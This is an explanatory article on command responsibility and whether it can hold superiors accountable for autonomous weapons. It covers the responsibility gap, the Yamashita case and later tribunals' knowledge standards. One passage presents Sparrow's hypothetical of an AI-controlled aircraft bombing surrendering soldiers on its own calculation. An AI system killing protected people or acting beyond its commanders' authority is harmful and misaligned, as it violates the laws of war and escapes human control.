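# Command responsibility and the accountability of superiors for autonomous weapons and AI agents

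## What command responsibility is and why it is proposed for machines

Command responsibility is the rule of international criminal law that makes superiors punishable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them. Lawyers also call it superior responsibility, because it covers civilian leaders as well as officers. *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* (2021), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recounts that the rule took shape in trials after the Second World War, including that of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, and that states wrote its principles into treaty law in 1977. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda later applied versions of the rule. The International Criminal Court applies the version in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, *Responsibility of commanders and other superiors*.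 The drafters of these texts had human superiors and human subordinates in mind, and lawyers now disagree about whether the rule can also cover a commander whose weapon picks its own targets.

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone over a stretch of road to find and destroy armoured vehicles. The drone's software compares sensor data with a stored profile of such vehicles, and no person approves the individual strike. It attacks a column of farm machinery and kills the civilians riding on it. Nobody intended or expected these deaths. The commander wanted tanks destroyed, the operator followed the manual, and the engineers had seen nothing of the kind when they tested the software.

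The drone is an autonomous weapon system, a term states have not agreed how to define. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses it for weapons that, once activated, can identify and select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A weapon that a person supervises and can override still meets this definition if its normal functioning needs no human input. People set the target profile in advance, and the weapon's surroundings later trigger the strike. This timing is what matters for the law, because whoever deploys the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or where, or when.

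### Why the killing may be no war crime

A crime ordinarily has two parts. The *actus reus* is the outward conduct, here an attack that strikes civilians, and the *mens rea* is the state of mind that the crime requires. The mental requirement for the war crime of attacking civilians is hard to meet. The Rome Statute covers only attacks that someone "intentionally" directs against civilians, and its general standard for *mens rea* is "intent and knowledge". Spadaro (2023) points out in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that the Appeals Chamber of the International Criminal Court has read this standard to require virtual certainty that the consequence will follow.

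The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets a slightly lower standard, using the word "wilfully". The ICRC interprets this to include recklessness, which means foreseeing a risk and taking it anyway, but not ordinary negligence. Whether recklessness is enough at the International Criminal Court remains disputed. An accident that no one foresaw meets neither standard because, as Bo and colleagues explain, people cannot intend or know what they were unable to foresee. The laws of war require attackers to take precautions, such as verifying the target, but failing to take them is not in itself a war crime. The commander's state may still be responsible for a breach of these laws, under separate rules that do not determine individual guilt.

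A prosecutor investigating the strike on the road would therefore find something like a criminal act (actus reus), but no person with the mental state that the crime requires.

### The three elements

A superior is a person who has authority or actual control over others, and a subordinate is a person under that authority or control. The underlying crime is the offence the subordinate commits. Command responsibility requires such a crime and links the superior to it through three elements.

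The first is a superior-subordinate relationship in which the superior has effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish subordinates' conduct. Formal rank is not decisive. According to the ICRC, political leaders can qualify, as can people with no formal position who exercise authority in fact. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, judges of the International Criminal Court listed signs of effective control, which Spadaro reproduces. They include the power to issue orders and see that troops follow them, to discipline or remove people, and to send forces into combat and withdraw them. In its Čelebići judgment, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, the Yugoslavia tribunal explained that control is required because the doctrine rests on the "power of the superior to control the acts of his subordinates".

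Command responsibility also requires knowledge, which may be actual or constructive. A court may infer actual knowledge from circumstantial evidence but may not presume it. Constructive knowledge means that the law treats the superior as someone who ought to have known. Courts word this standard differently (some use "had reason to know", others "should have known"), and the difference can affect whether a superior is liable.

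Finally, the superior must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. Necessary measures are those suited to fulfilling the superior's duty, and reasonable measures are those within the superior's actual power. Spadaro's examples from the case law are training troops in the laws of war, obtaining reports on how operations went, issuing orders to correct a bad practice, and conducting operations in ways that lower the risk of particular crimes. The duties to prevent and to punish are separate, so a superior who knew that a crime was coming and let it happen cannot make up for it by punishing the culprits afterwards. Prosecutors before the Yugoslavia tribunal did not have to prove that the superior's inaction caused the crime, although the Rome Statute refers to crimes committed "as a result of" a failure to exercise control properly.

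Command responsibility makes superiors liable for failing to act, even if they gave no order. It therefore differs from liability for ordering a crime, which requires a positive act. It also differs from an employer's no-fault liability, because a superior who took every necessary and reasonable step has committed no offence, while even a careful employer may have to pay for the wrongs of staff.

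It is harder to say what the superior is guilty of. Spadaro reports that the prevailing view among judges and scholars is that superiors are responsible for their subordinates' crimes themselves, not for a separate offence of neglect. Critics have long objected that this convicts people of more than they did. The Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals softened this view somewhat. According to the ICRC's summary of their case law, commanders are held responsible in proportion to the gravity of their subordinates' crimes, but not as though they had committed those crimes in person.

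### The responsibility gap

Lawyers turned to command responsibility because of a philosophical problem that is older than most of the weapons in question. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle, which few people would reject, that a person is responsible only for what they control. Control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. This principle works well enough for ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies what the device will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly takes on responsibility for the results. If the device departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

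A machine that keeps learning while in use fits neither half of this scheme. Matthias's examples are mostly civilian and everyday. In one, an adaptive lift in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had altered its own parameters to suit the building's traffic, so no one at the factory could have predicted what it would do that morning.

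Better engineering would not remove this defect. Such a lift learns by trial and error, so errors are part of the method. If it stores what it has learned in a neural network, an engineer cannot read the contents directly and can only run test cases. Matthias describes a gradual transfer of control, from the programmer who writes every line to the designer of a system that rewrites itself and operates where its maker cannot observe it. By the end of that process, nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to be justly held responsible for them. Society can either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face what he called a responsibility gap.

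The argument's weakness is that it concerns particular outcomes. Matthias sets aside statistical foresight because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee how a particular lift will run today. Yet people do blame one another for managing known risks badly, and Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers. That concession matters for commanders because they rarely control a particular outcome but often know a good deal about the risk.

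*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) asks who is to blame when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. In its example, an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signaled their surrender. The bombing follows from the system's own calculation, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and involves no malfunction or targeting error. A person who did this would immediately be charged with a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame when a machine does it.

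The programmers are to blame only if they were negligent. They may have told the buyer that the system could attack the wrong target, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as with artillery, where whoever orders the firing accepts the risk that a shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely imprecise. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and beyond some point holding the officer responsible becomes unfair. Sparrow also rules out holding the machine responsible. Responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, which on his account requires something that can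 suffer, and no foreseeable weapon can suffer in a way that would satisfy a grieving relative.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that their commanders do not control them but too little to be held fully responsible. He argues that a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so using autonomous weapons is morally wrong if no one can be held responsible for the deaths they cause.

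Sparrow and Matthias explain the responsibility gap somewhat differently. Matthias attributes it to the fact that nobody can predict what the machine will do. Sparrow thinks the main problem is control rather than prediction. A child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the adult who sends the child still does not control what the child decides. Sparrow's argument therefore depends on machines that make their own choices in some strong sense, and he granted that the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. Matthias's argument requires less autonomy, and it is the one that fits the drone over the road.

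### Why the doctrine looks attractive

Both philosophers look for a person with control over the act. Command responsibility instead requires control over whoever acts and a failure to use that control. The doctrine already covers people who neither committed nor ordered the crime. A general can be guilty when a soldier commits a crime in a village the general has never heard of. Spadaro observes that prosecutors have often relied on the doctrine when they could not prove a leader's direct involvement, and that it matches a widespread moral sense that people in charge should answer for failing to make those under them follow the rules.

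Command responsibility also eases the problem of the missing state of mind, because a prosecutor has to show only that the superior knew or should have known of the crimes and did too little, not that the superior meant civilians to die. A court can also look beyond the moment of the strike. Bo and colleagues mention the programming of target profiles, the authority to deploy and the context of use as decisions for which a commander might have to account. The idea suits the way armies already work. According to *Duty of commanders*, in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, authority always comes with responsibility in the laws of war. In 2019, government experts at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons affirmed that the weapons' operation belongs within a responsible chain of human command and control.

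Suppose that in the drone case the commander had received two reports a week earlier that the software had mistaken tractors for armoured vehicles, filed them, and sent the drone out again. Intent to kill civilians would still be hard to prove. But the commander had been warned, had the power to ground the drone, and did nothing, which looks very much like the conduct that command responsibility punishes.

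The underlying crime is missing. The operator knew nothing of the reports and so lacked the mens rea, and a drone, having no mind, cannot form it. If the superior's guilt derives from a subordinate's crime, there is so far no basis for finding the superior guilty.

There are four responses to this difficulty. Buchan and Tsagourias hold that the machine can count as the subordinate, because a commander can direct, limit and withdraw it much as one does with troops. Spadaro describes this argument but rejects it, holding that control over a tool differs in kind from control over people. A third group, whose view is close to Heller's that critics overstate the gap, holds that the ordinary criminal liability of the people who build, deploy and operate these weapons is enough. The fourth proposal is to keep the superior's duties but change the offence, so that a court could punish the failure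 to supervise without first finding a guilty subordinate.

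## The Yamashita case

All four responses start from the duties that a superior owes. The leading early case on those duties is the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, which a United States military commission held in Manila in 1945. Parks (1973), in *Command Responsibility for War Crimes*, called it the most controversial of the trials on the subject. Part of the trouble is that people who cite the case mean different things by it. Some mean the commission's findings of fact, and some mean the US Supreme Court's decision after Yamashita's lawyers took the case there. Others mean a "Yamashita standard" under which a general answers for whatever the troops do, although neither the commission nor the Court laid down such a rule.

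### The charge

Yamashita took command of Japan's Fourteenth Army Group in the Philippines on 9 October 1944, eleven days before American forces landed on Leyte. He was also military governor of the islands. Over the following eleven months, Japanese troops killed civilians and prisoners throughout the Philippines. According to Parks's account of the trial record, they killed more than 8,000 unarmed men, women and children in Manila alone, mostly during two weeks of February 1945. Yamashita surrendered on 3 September, and the Americans served him with a charge about three weeks later.

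According to *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita*, the United Nations War Crimes Commission's 1948 report on the case, prosecutors accused Yamashita of having "failed to discharge his duty as commander" by not controlling his troops, "permitting them to commit" atrocities. They did not accuse him of killing anyone or ordering anyone to kill. When the defence complained that the charge was too vague to answer, the prosecutors listed 64 incidents or groups of incidents, then added another 59 three weeks later. The 123 entries include a plan to exterminate much of the population of Batangas province, with more than 25,000 victims, and the killing of a single American civilian in an internment camp at Los Baños.

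No entry in the bill of particulars specified what Yamashita himself had done or failed to do. The defence argued that he was accused "solely of having been something, namely commander of the Japanese forces". It asked who had given permission for the crimes, to whom, and when, but the commission refused to make the prosecutors answer.

The prosecution had two theories. In opening, the lead prosecutor said that Yamashita must have learned of such notorious atrocities if he was making any effort to do his job, and that if he was ignorant of them he "took affirmative action not to know". By the end of the trial, the prosecutor was also calling the case one of criminal negligence, arguing that Yamashita had a duty to find out what his troops were doing and comparing him to anyone in charge of a "dangerous instrumentality" who fails to take proper care with it.

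Yamashita testified that he had neither ordered the crimes nor known of them, and that he would have tried to prevent them if he had known. His lawyers added that he could not have stopped them. Guerrillas and American attacks had disrupted communications, and more than 30,000 troops in the islands were at first outside his command. The naval troops who did much of the killing in Manila came under him only in January 1945, and only for operations, not discipline. This last point concerns what lawyers now call effective control. The prosecution replied that Yamashita's chief of staff, Akira Muto, had conceded that an officer in that position had the authority and the duty to restrain such troops. Another tribunal later tried the Japanese admiral Soemu Toyoda for the same crimes in Manila. Parks notes that it acquitted him on the ground that Yamashita was responsible for the naval troops.

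### What the commission found

The members of the commission were army officers, none of them a lawyer. They heard 286 witnesses, received 423 exhibits and gave judgment on 7 December 1945. They concluded that troops under Yamashita's command had committed a series of atrocities throughout the islands, many of them methodically supervised by officers, and that Yamashita had "failed to provide effective control" of those troops as the circumstances required. On that basis they sentenced him to death by hanging.

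The commission did not find that Yamashita ordered the crimes, and it did not expressly find that he knew of them. It did state in its judgment that he must have either "wilfully permitted" or "secretly ordered" crimes so widespread, but only when summarising the prosecution's evidence.

The commission thought it "absurd" to treat a commander as a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder. But it said that where murder and rape are widespread and a commander makes no effective attempt "to discover and control the criminal acts", he may be criminally liable, depending on the nature of the crimes and the circumstances. The word "discover" suggests a duty to look for crimes. The commission also remarked that the Japanese commanders had made no personal inspections or independent checks, and that by their own testimony they seemed to "operate in a vacuum".

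The phrase "should have known" appears in neither the commission's findings nor the Supreme Court's reasoning on the charge. Two days after the verdict, the staff judge advocate, an army lawyer who reviewed the trial for the general who had convened it, used a similar test. He wrote that Yamashita "knew or had the means to know" of the atrocities, and that his failure to inform himself was a criminal dereliction of duty. *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* repeats this passage almost word for word as its own comment, so its readers can easily mistake the test for the ground of the conviction.

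Five of Yamashita's defence lawyers petitioned for clemency. They wrote that the commission had, at worst, convicted him of "unintentional ordinary negligence", and that hanging was a wholly disproportionate punishment for it. They added that no general should hang because his army's inspection practices differed from those of the American army. The reviewing generals rejected the petition.

### What the Supreme Court held

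Yamashita's lawyers had meanwhile asked the Supreme Court to declare his detention and trial unlawful. Most of their objections concerned procedure, such as the commission's power to sit after the fighting had ended and its use of hearsay and affidavits. On command responsibility, they argued that the charge described no violation of the law of war, because it did not allege that Yamashita had committed or directed any of the acts.

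On 4 February 1946 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the petition in *United States, In re Yamashita* (1946), with two justices dissenting. Writing for the majority, Chief Justice Harlan Stone started from the undisputed point that the listed acts violated the law of war. He wrote that the purpose of that law is to protect civilians and prisoners from brutality. Unrestrained troops would almost certainly commit such acts, he reasoned, so the purpose would largely fail if commanders could go unpunished for neglecting to take reasonable steps to prevent them. The law of war must therefore work through commanders, "who are to some extent responsible for their subordinates".

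Stone then looked for this principle in the treaties. The rules annexed to the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907 require lawful forces to have a commander "responsible for his subordinates", and require an occupying commander to do everything possible to ensure public order and safety. The Tenth Hague Convention and the 1929 Geneva Convention on the wounded and sick give commanders-in-chief similar tasks. Stone concluded from these provisions that Yamashita had a duty to protect civilians and prisoners by taking whatever steps were "within his power and appropriate in the circumstances". The charge accused Yamashita of breaching that duty, so it stated a violation of the law of war.

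This argument is weakest where it moves from a duty to a crime. The treaty provisions that Stone quoted impose duties on commanders but do not make failure a punishable offence. Stone filled the gap with the argument from purpose and with two American military orders issued in the Philippines in 1901. One concerned an officer who took no measures to prevent a murder committed in the officer's presence. Under the other, an officer could be guilty of failing to prevent a murder only if the officer had "the power to prevent" it. These orders support punishing a failure to act, but the officer in the first order knew about the murder, whereas Yamashita denied knowing about the crimes of the troops.

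The decision was narrow, because the Court left it to the commission's officers to appraise the evidence and decide what measures Yamashita had taken and whether they were enough. Stone noted that nobody contended the officers had held Yamashita responsible for failing to do what was beyond his control. But the majority also stated that the commission, "upon the facts found", could properly convict. Those facts included no express finding that Yamashita knew of the crimes, so the remark gives some support to the view that the Court accepted a conviction for negligence. Stone never stated whether knowledge was required.

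The majority also treated Yamashita's own conduct as the wrong. Stone wrote that the "gist of the charge" was a breach of the commander's duty, whereas the commission had written of liability for the troops' lawless acts. Lawyers still disagree about whether a superior is guilty of the breach or of the troops' crimes.

General Douglas MacArthur, who had ordered the trial, confirmed the sentence on 7 February, writing that he had looked for a mitigating circumstance and found none. Four days later, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a petition from another Japanese general, Masaharu Homma, in *Application of Homma* (1946), relying on its Yamashita decision. The Army hanged Yamashita on 23 February.

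### Murphy's dissent

Justice Frank Murphy agreed that the commission was lawfully created, but could not find a recognised crime in the charge. He restated the charge as if the victors were addressing Yamashita. In his version, they said they had done everything possible to destroy Yamashita's communications and his control over his men, and had succeeded. They then charged him with "the crime of inefficiency in controlling your troops" and said they would judge him by the disorganisation that they had largely created.

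Murphy backed his rhetoric with a legal argument. He read the phrase "responsible for his subordinates" as most textbooks did, to mean that a commander must answer to some higher authority or be able to control the troops. Neither meaning made the commander a criminal when they misbehaved. Murphy argued that the duty to keep public order applied to the commander of an occupying force, while Yamashita led an army under devastating attack. He also cited a sentence in the US Army's manual that had allowed for punishing commanders under whose authority troops committed war crimes. In November 1944, the Army replaced it with one that mentioned only people who broke the laws of war and people who gave the orders. In the earlier cases Murphy could find, the officers had either ordered a crime or known that one was coming and failed to use their power to stop it.

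Murphy accepted that commanders might be punished for "clear and unlawful failures to prevent atrocities", and wrote that the problem would be "entirely different" if there had been some element of knowledge.

The majority answered the complaint about disorganisation in the opinion's fourth footnote. Stone pointed out there that the commission had considered the speed of the American advance, the errors of Yamashita's predecessors, and the army's poor supplies, communications and morale. It had "nonetheless found" that Yamashita did not take the measures that the circumstances required. This answers part of Murphy's objection, because a duty that shrinks with the commander's power does not hold a retreating general to peacetime standards.

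Stone's opinion does not fully answer Murphy's objection. The commission found that Yamashita had failed to provide effective control, which describes a result. Stone changed this slightly into a finding about conduct, that Yamashita "had not taken such measures to control his troops" as were required. A commander who did everything possible and still lost control would fit the commission's wording but not Stone's. Apart from its remarks about inspections, the commission never identified a step that Yamashita could have taken and did not. Murphy was right that a court cannot judge whether a general under attack did enough without knowing what more he could have done.

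On the facts, though, Murphy exaggerated Yamashita's helplessness. Parks cites testimony that Yamashita's headquarters could still communicate with Manila until June 1945, well after the massacres there. Yamashita needed no communications to learn of other crimes. From the end of October 1944, Japanese troops held four hundred disabled American prisoners at Fort McKinley, where he had his headquarters until late December. The prisoners lived in one building without beds, on two cups of boiled rice and greens a day, with some rotten meat once a week. Yamashita was within walking distance but never inspected the camp or sent anyone else to.

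### What Yamashita knew

Justice Wiley Rutledge, the other dissenter, pointed out that the findings did not show whether the commission had convicted Yamashita of knowingly allowing the crimes or merely of not preventing them. "Permitting" could mean either, and the charge, the evidence and the findings were all open to both readings. Rutledge thought such ambiguity intolerable in a capital case. He also accepted the defence's statement that the only proof that Yamashita knew of the crimes consisted of affidavits and depositions, which nobody could test by cross-examination.

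Rutledge admitted that he could not fully verify that statement, and the trial record contradicts it. Several witnesses testified in person about what Yamashita knew, though some of their evidence was poor. Narciso Lapus, secretary to the pro-Japanese Filipino general Artemio Ricarte, testified that Ricarte had told him Yamashita had ordered the destruction of Manila and of any population that favoured the Americans. Joaquin Galang claimed to have overheard Yamashita refuse to withdraw the order, with Ricarte's young grandson interpreting, but the grandson denied interpreting any such conversation. Lapus and Galang were both in American custody as suspected collaborators and had earlier offered information in return for their freedom.

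The testimony of Yamashita's own chief legal officer, Colonel Hideo Nishiharu, is harder to dismiss. Nishiharu said that in December 1944 he told Yamashita there was no time to try a large number of suspected guerrillas, and suggested leaving their punishment to officers working with the military police. He said Yamashita nodded. About 600 people were then put to death without a proper trial. An interpreter in Nishiharu's office said about 2,000 cases were disposed of in a single week. Yamashita and Muto both denied that the conversation about the guerrillas took place.

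Parks, a Marine Corps officer who taught at the US Army's law school, argues that this testimony and the pattern of the crimes make Yamashita's denial improbable. The killings were numerous, widespread and alike in method, and officers often supervised them. In Manila the killers gathered their victims in large buildings, used methods that saved ammunition, and sometimes prepared the site in advance. Written orders from units under Yamashita survived. Parks also relies on the Tokyo war crimes tribunal, which tried Muto partly on evidence from the Yamashita record and found his claim to have known nothing "wholly incredible".

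A. Frank Reel, one of Yamashita's defence lawyers, gave the opposite account in a 1949 book. According to Parks, Reel claimed that the commission had lost patience with Nishiharu and in effect discarded his evidence. Parks read the transcript and concluded that the commission had instead lost patience with Reel's long cross-examination, which continued for another twenty-one pages. One of the prosecutors told Parks in 1972 that he believed the commission had accepted Nishiharu's testimony, though a prosecutor is not a neutral source on this point.

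Parks has the stronger argument in this exchange, but his evidence proves less than he needs it to. If Nishiharu told the truth, Yamashita approved summary executions in December, but that does not show he knew of the massacres in Manila two months later. Signs of planning show that somebody gave orders, but not that it was Yamashita. Parks himself mentions a claim by the writer David Bergamini that the order to massacre came from Tokyo and that Yamashita's subordinates carried it out despite his efforts to prevent it. If the claim is true, Yamashita did not give the order, but he must have known of it to resist it, which would defeat his defence of ignorance.

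### The "Yamashita standard"

Because the commission did not specify what it was punishing, later writers have drawn very different rules from the case. Parks lists four grounds on which the commission might have convicted Yamashita. He could have ordered the crimes, acquiesced in them once he learned of them, or learned of them and failed to take proper measures. Fourth, the crimes could have been so widespread that his neglect amounted to a "wanton, immoral disregard" of what his troops were doing. All four grounds require fault. But Parks takes the wording of the fourth from the High Command case, a later trial at Nuremberg, and applies it to a judgment that does not contain it.

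The army reviewer's test, that Yamashita knew or had the means to know, is less demanding. Under it, a commander who could have learned of the crimes through ordinary inquiries is guilty even if he suspected nothing. This is liability for negligence. A death sentence for negligence may be too harsh, as the clemency plea argued, but negligence is still a fault, and a commander who inquired diligently and found nothing would not be guilty. *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* treats whether commanders had a duty to inquire as unsettled. On its reading, the commission seemed to assume they did, and the Supreme Court left the possibility open.

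At the start, the defence read the charge as one of strict liability and complained that it punished their client for being the commander. Parks associates this reading with Telford Taylor, the American prosecutor in the High Command case, who argued unsuccessfully for strict liability in that trial. In a television interview in January 1971, during the Vietnam War, Taylor suggested that President Lyndon Johnson and General William Westmoreland might well meet Yamashita's fate if courts judged them by the same standard. If that standard requires only that the troops committed widespread crimes, it is liability without fault, because nothing the commander knew or did could be a defence. The charge as Murphy understood it also imposes liability without fault, because it would convict a general for losing control that no general could have kept.

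Neither version fits the Court's opinion, which limited the duty to measures within the commander's power. The commission did not adopt strict liability as a rule either, since it held a commander liable only if he had made no effective attempt to discover and control the crimes. There is a stronger case for calling the conviction itself strict, because the commission never explained what a competent general in Yamashita's position would have done. Leaving aside the lack of an underlying crime, strict liability would convict the commander who sent the drone over the road however carefully the army had tested the software. Under the reviewer's test, a court would have to ask whether reports of earlier mistakes could have been found.

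## How later tribunals defined what a superior must know

The army lawyer who reviewed Yamashita's trial thought it was enough for guilt that the general had the means to know of the crimes. Most later courts agreed that a superior can be guilty without actually knowing of crimes, but they disagreed about whether a superior who has heard nothing about them must investigate.

Older rules mostly tied responsibility to what a superior actually knew. Parks quotes the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who held rulers responsible for a subject's crime "if they knew it" and could have prevented it. The Massachusetts Articles of War of 1775 made an officer punishable for soldiers' violence against inhabitants if someone complained and the officer refused to see justice done. After 1945 there was still no agreed international test. According to Parks, tribunals generally applied the standard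 of the country that convened them, and the Soviet Union used its own concept of criminal negligence.

### From Nuremberg to My Lai

In the High Command case of 1948, a United States tribunal at Nuremberg tried senior German officers for crimes that included the killing of prisoners and civilians on the eastern front. The judges reasoned that a general commanding a huge front cannot follow everything subordinates do and may assume they will carry out their tasks lawfully. Guilt therefore required "a personal dereliction". If the officer had no direct part in the crime, the failure to supervise had to show a "wanton, immoral disregard" of subordinates' actions, so serious that it amounted to acquiescence. The judges called this criminal negligence, but the standard required much more than ordinary carelessness, because a person can hardly acquiesce in something they do not suspect.

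Another American tribunal at Nuremberg was stricter in the Hostages case, decided the same year. The defendants were generals whose troops had executed thousands of hostages in south-eastern Europe. The judges held that a commanding general could not plead ignorance of reports sent to his own headquarters. He also neglected his duty if he did not ask for more information when a report was plainly inadequate on its face, though this duty to inquire arose only once there was a report.

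The US Army's 1956 manual on land warfare went a little further, making a commander responsible if he actually knew of his troops' war crimes or should have known of them "through reports received by him or through other means". In 1971, an American military judge applied a narrower test to Captain Ernest Medina, the US officer whose company had killed several hundred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam on 16 March 1968. Prosecutors argued that Medina learned of the killing while it was going on and let it continue. Medina replied that he found out too late to stop it.

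At Medina's court-martial in 1971, the judge told the panel of officers that the law required "actual knowledge plus a wrongful failure to act", and that presence at the scene was not enough. The panel acquitted him. Court-martial panels give no reasons, so nobody can say whether the manual's wording would have changed the result. Medina, a captain who had been close to the killing, benefited from a test that no one had applied to Yamashita.

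### The 1977 compromise

States first wrote a knowledge standard into a treaty in the First Additional Protocol. An early draft would have covered superiors who "knew or should have known" of a breach, but the delegates settled on narrower wording. Under Article 86, superiors are responsible if they knew, "or had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that a subordinate was committing a breach or was going to commit one. This covers superiors who failed to draw a conclusion that a sensible superior would have drawn, but only if they had some information to draw it from.

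Under Article 87, states must require commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches, and to make sure that their troops know the rules. Commanders could hardly do this without some system for learning what their troops are doing, so lawyers who favour a duty to inquire read the two articles together. Their opponents reply that Article 87 requires a commander to act against particular breaches only when the commander "is aware" of them.

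### Information already in the superior's hands

The United Nations set up the Yugoslavia tribunal in 1993 and the Rwanda tribunal in 1994. Both statutes made superiors liable if they "knew or had reason to know" of their subordinates' crimes. The main appeal rulings on "had reason to know" appear in *Had reason to know standard*, a page in the case-law database of the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT), which succeeded the two tribunals.

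The leading case concerned Čelebići, a camp in central Bosnia where guards killed and tortured Serb detainees in 1992. On appeal, the prosecution argued that superiors also have reason to know of crimes when they lack information because they seriously neglected their duty to obtain it. The appeals judges rejected this argument in 2001. In their view, the statute punished superiors who failed to act despite what they knew, and neglecting to acquire knowledge was not an offence under it. The prosecution had to show that the superior already had information, even if only general, that warned of possible crimes.

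This requirement of notice is not hard to meet. The information may be oral, and it need not give details of any crime. The judges gave the example of a commander who hears that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission. The superior need not have read or absorbed the information, as long as it was available to him. An unread report on his desk therefore counts as notice, but a report that was never written because he didn't ask for one does not.

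The judges had good reason to draw the line there, because a criminal court should not add a negligence offence to a statute that does not contain one. But the rule can favour superiors who take no interest in what their troops do. In the Brđanin case of 2004, which ICC (2009) cites, trial judges partly addressed this problem by noting that a court may presume knowledge if a superior had the means to learn of a crime and deliberately chose not to. This presumption covers a commander who avoids reports on purpose, but not one who is merely lazy.

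The tribunal's own judges had disagreed about this. In March 2000, eleven months before the Čelebići appeal judgment, a trial chamber convicted Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander. It held that ignorance was no defence if it resulted from negligence in the commander's duties, though a commander who had been diligent could not be blamed for it. In 2004 the appeals judges corrected this reading, ruling it inconsistent with Čelebići.

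The appeals judges of the Rwanda tribunal took the same position in 2002, in the case of Ignace Bagilishema, a mayor during the 1994 genocide. The trial judges had treated criminal negligence as a third basis of liability, alongside actual knowledge and reason to know. The appeals judges called this an error of law and advised trial chambers not to "describe superior responsibility in terms of negligence at all". They also distinguished information that the superior's own subordinates might commit crimes from information about the general situation, which every official in the country may have during a genocide.

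#### How much warning is enough

Later appeals dealt with how strong the warning has to be. Pavle Strugar was a Yugoslav army general whose forces attacked Srđ, the hill above Dubrovnik, in December 1991 and shelled the city's Old Town, which they had shelled unlawfully before. The trial judges found that Strugar had been aware, before the attack, of "a real and obvious prospect" that his troops would do so again, but thought this was not enough because the evidence did not show a substantial likelihood. In 2008 the appeals judges held that this standard was too strict, and that notice of a risk is sufficient if the information is alarming enough to justify further inquiry. The Rwanda tribunal used almost the same test in a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network.

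An earlier crime by the same troops may warn a superior of later ones, depending on the circumstances. In the 2008 Hadžihasanović appeal, the judges said that a superior's failure to punish one crime should not automatically count as notice of the next. But they thought soldiers were likely to take impunity as acceptance or even encouragement, which makes new crimes more likely.

These rulings partly restore the duty to inquire that the Čelebići judges had rejected. Failing to look for information is not an offence, but once a superior has alarming information, the measures the law requires may include an inquiry. The appeals judges said that Milorad Krnojelac, who ran a Bosnian Serb prison at Foča, should at least have investigated once he had enough information to alert him to the risk of murders there.

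The superior's information must also point to the particular crime charged. Torture differs from other cruel treatment because the torturer acts for a particular purpose, such as obtaining a confession or punishing the victim. In Krnojelac's case, the appeals judges held that information about beatings does not by itself put a superior on notice of torture. The superior must have some information, even if only general, that guards may be beating prisoners for such a purpose. The judges found that Krnojelac had this information and convicted him of torture as a superior. For genocide, according to a 2014 appeal judgment of the Rwanda tribunal, the superior must know or have reason to know that the subordinates intend to destroy a group. Judges usually infer this from the circumstances.

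### A duty to find out

The 1998 Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) has separate tests for military and civilian superiors. Article 28(a) covers military commanders and people effectively acting as military commanders. They are liable if they knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" that their forces were committing or about to commit crimes.

The ICC's judges interpreted these words in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, who led the Movement for the Liberation of Congo (MLC). In October 2002 Bemba sent MLC troops into the Central African Republic to help its president, Ange-Félix Patassé, fight a rebellion. The troops stayed until March 2003, and some of them murdered, raped and pillaged.

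Prosecutors first tried to show that Bemba had committed the crimes jointly with Patassé, which required intent. They pointed to crimes by MLC troops on earlier operations, to looted cars he had allegedly kept, and to his decision to continue the operation after reports of crimes came in. The pre-trial judges, who decide whether the evidence justifies a trial, were not persuaded, finding that past crimes did not show Bemba was aware that new ones were virtually certain to follow. They sent the case to trial under Article 28(a) instead. The ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009) explains that "should have known" requires less fault than the statute's usual standard of intent and knowledge.

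The judges called it "a form of negligence" and held that it puts "more of an active duty" on commanders to find out what their troops are doing, and to inquire whether or not information about crimes is available at the time. This is the clearest break with Čelebići, because a commander can no longer rely on having received no reports.

A commentary published by International Justice Monitor, a website that follows international trials, pointed out that the pre-trial judges had defined the standard by quoting a paragraph of the 2000 Blaškić trial judgment without mentioning that the appeals judges had rejected that paragraph in 2004. According to the commentary, the mistake was serious enough to cast suspicion on everything the decision said about Bemba's knowledge.

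The omission is embarrassing, but it does not show that the judges misread Article 28, because the Blaškić appeal was about the words "had reason to know" and the Rome Statute uses different words. A better reason for caution is that the pre-trial judges found sufficient evidence that Bemba actually knew of the crimes, so their decision to send him to trial did not depend on a duty to inquire. They also declined to explore how the two standards differ, and added that the signs older tribunals had used to establish notice could be useful under the new standard.

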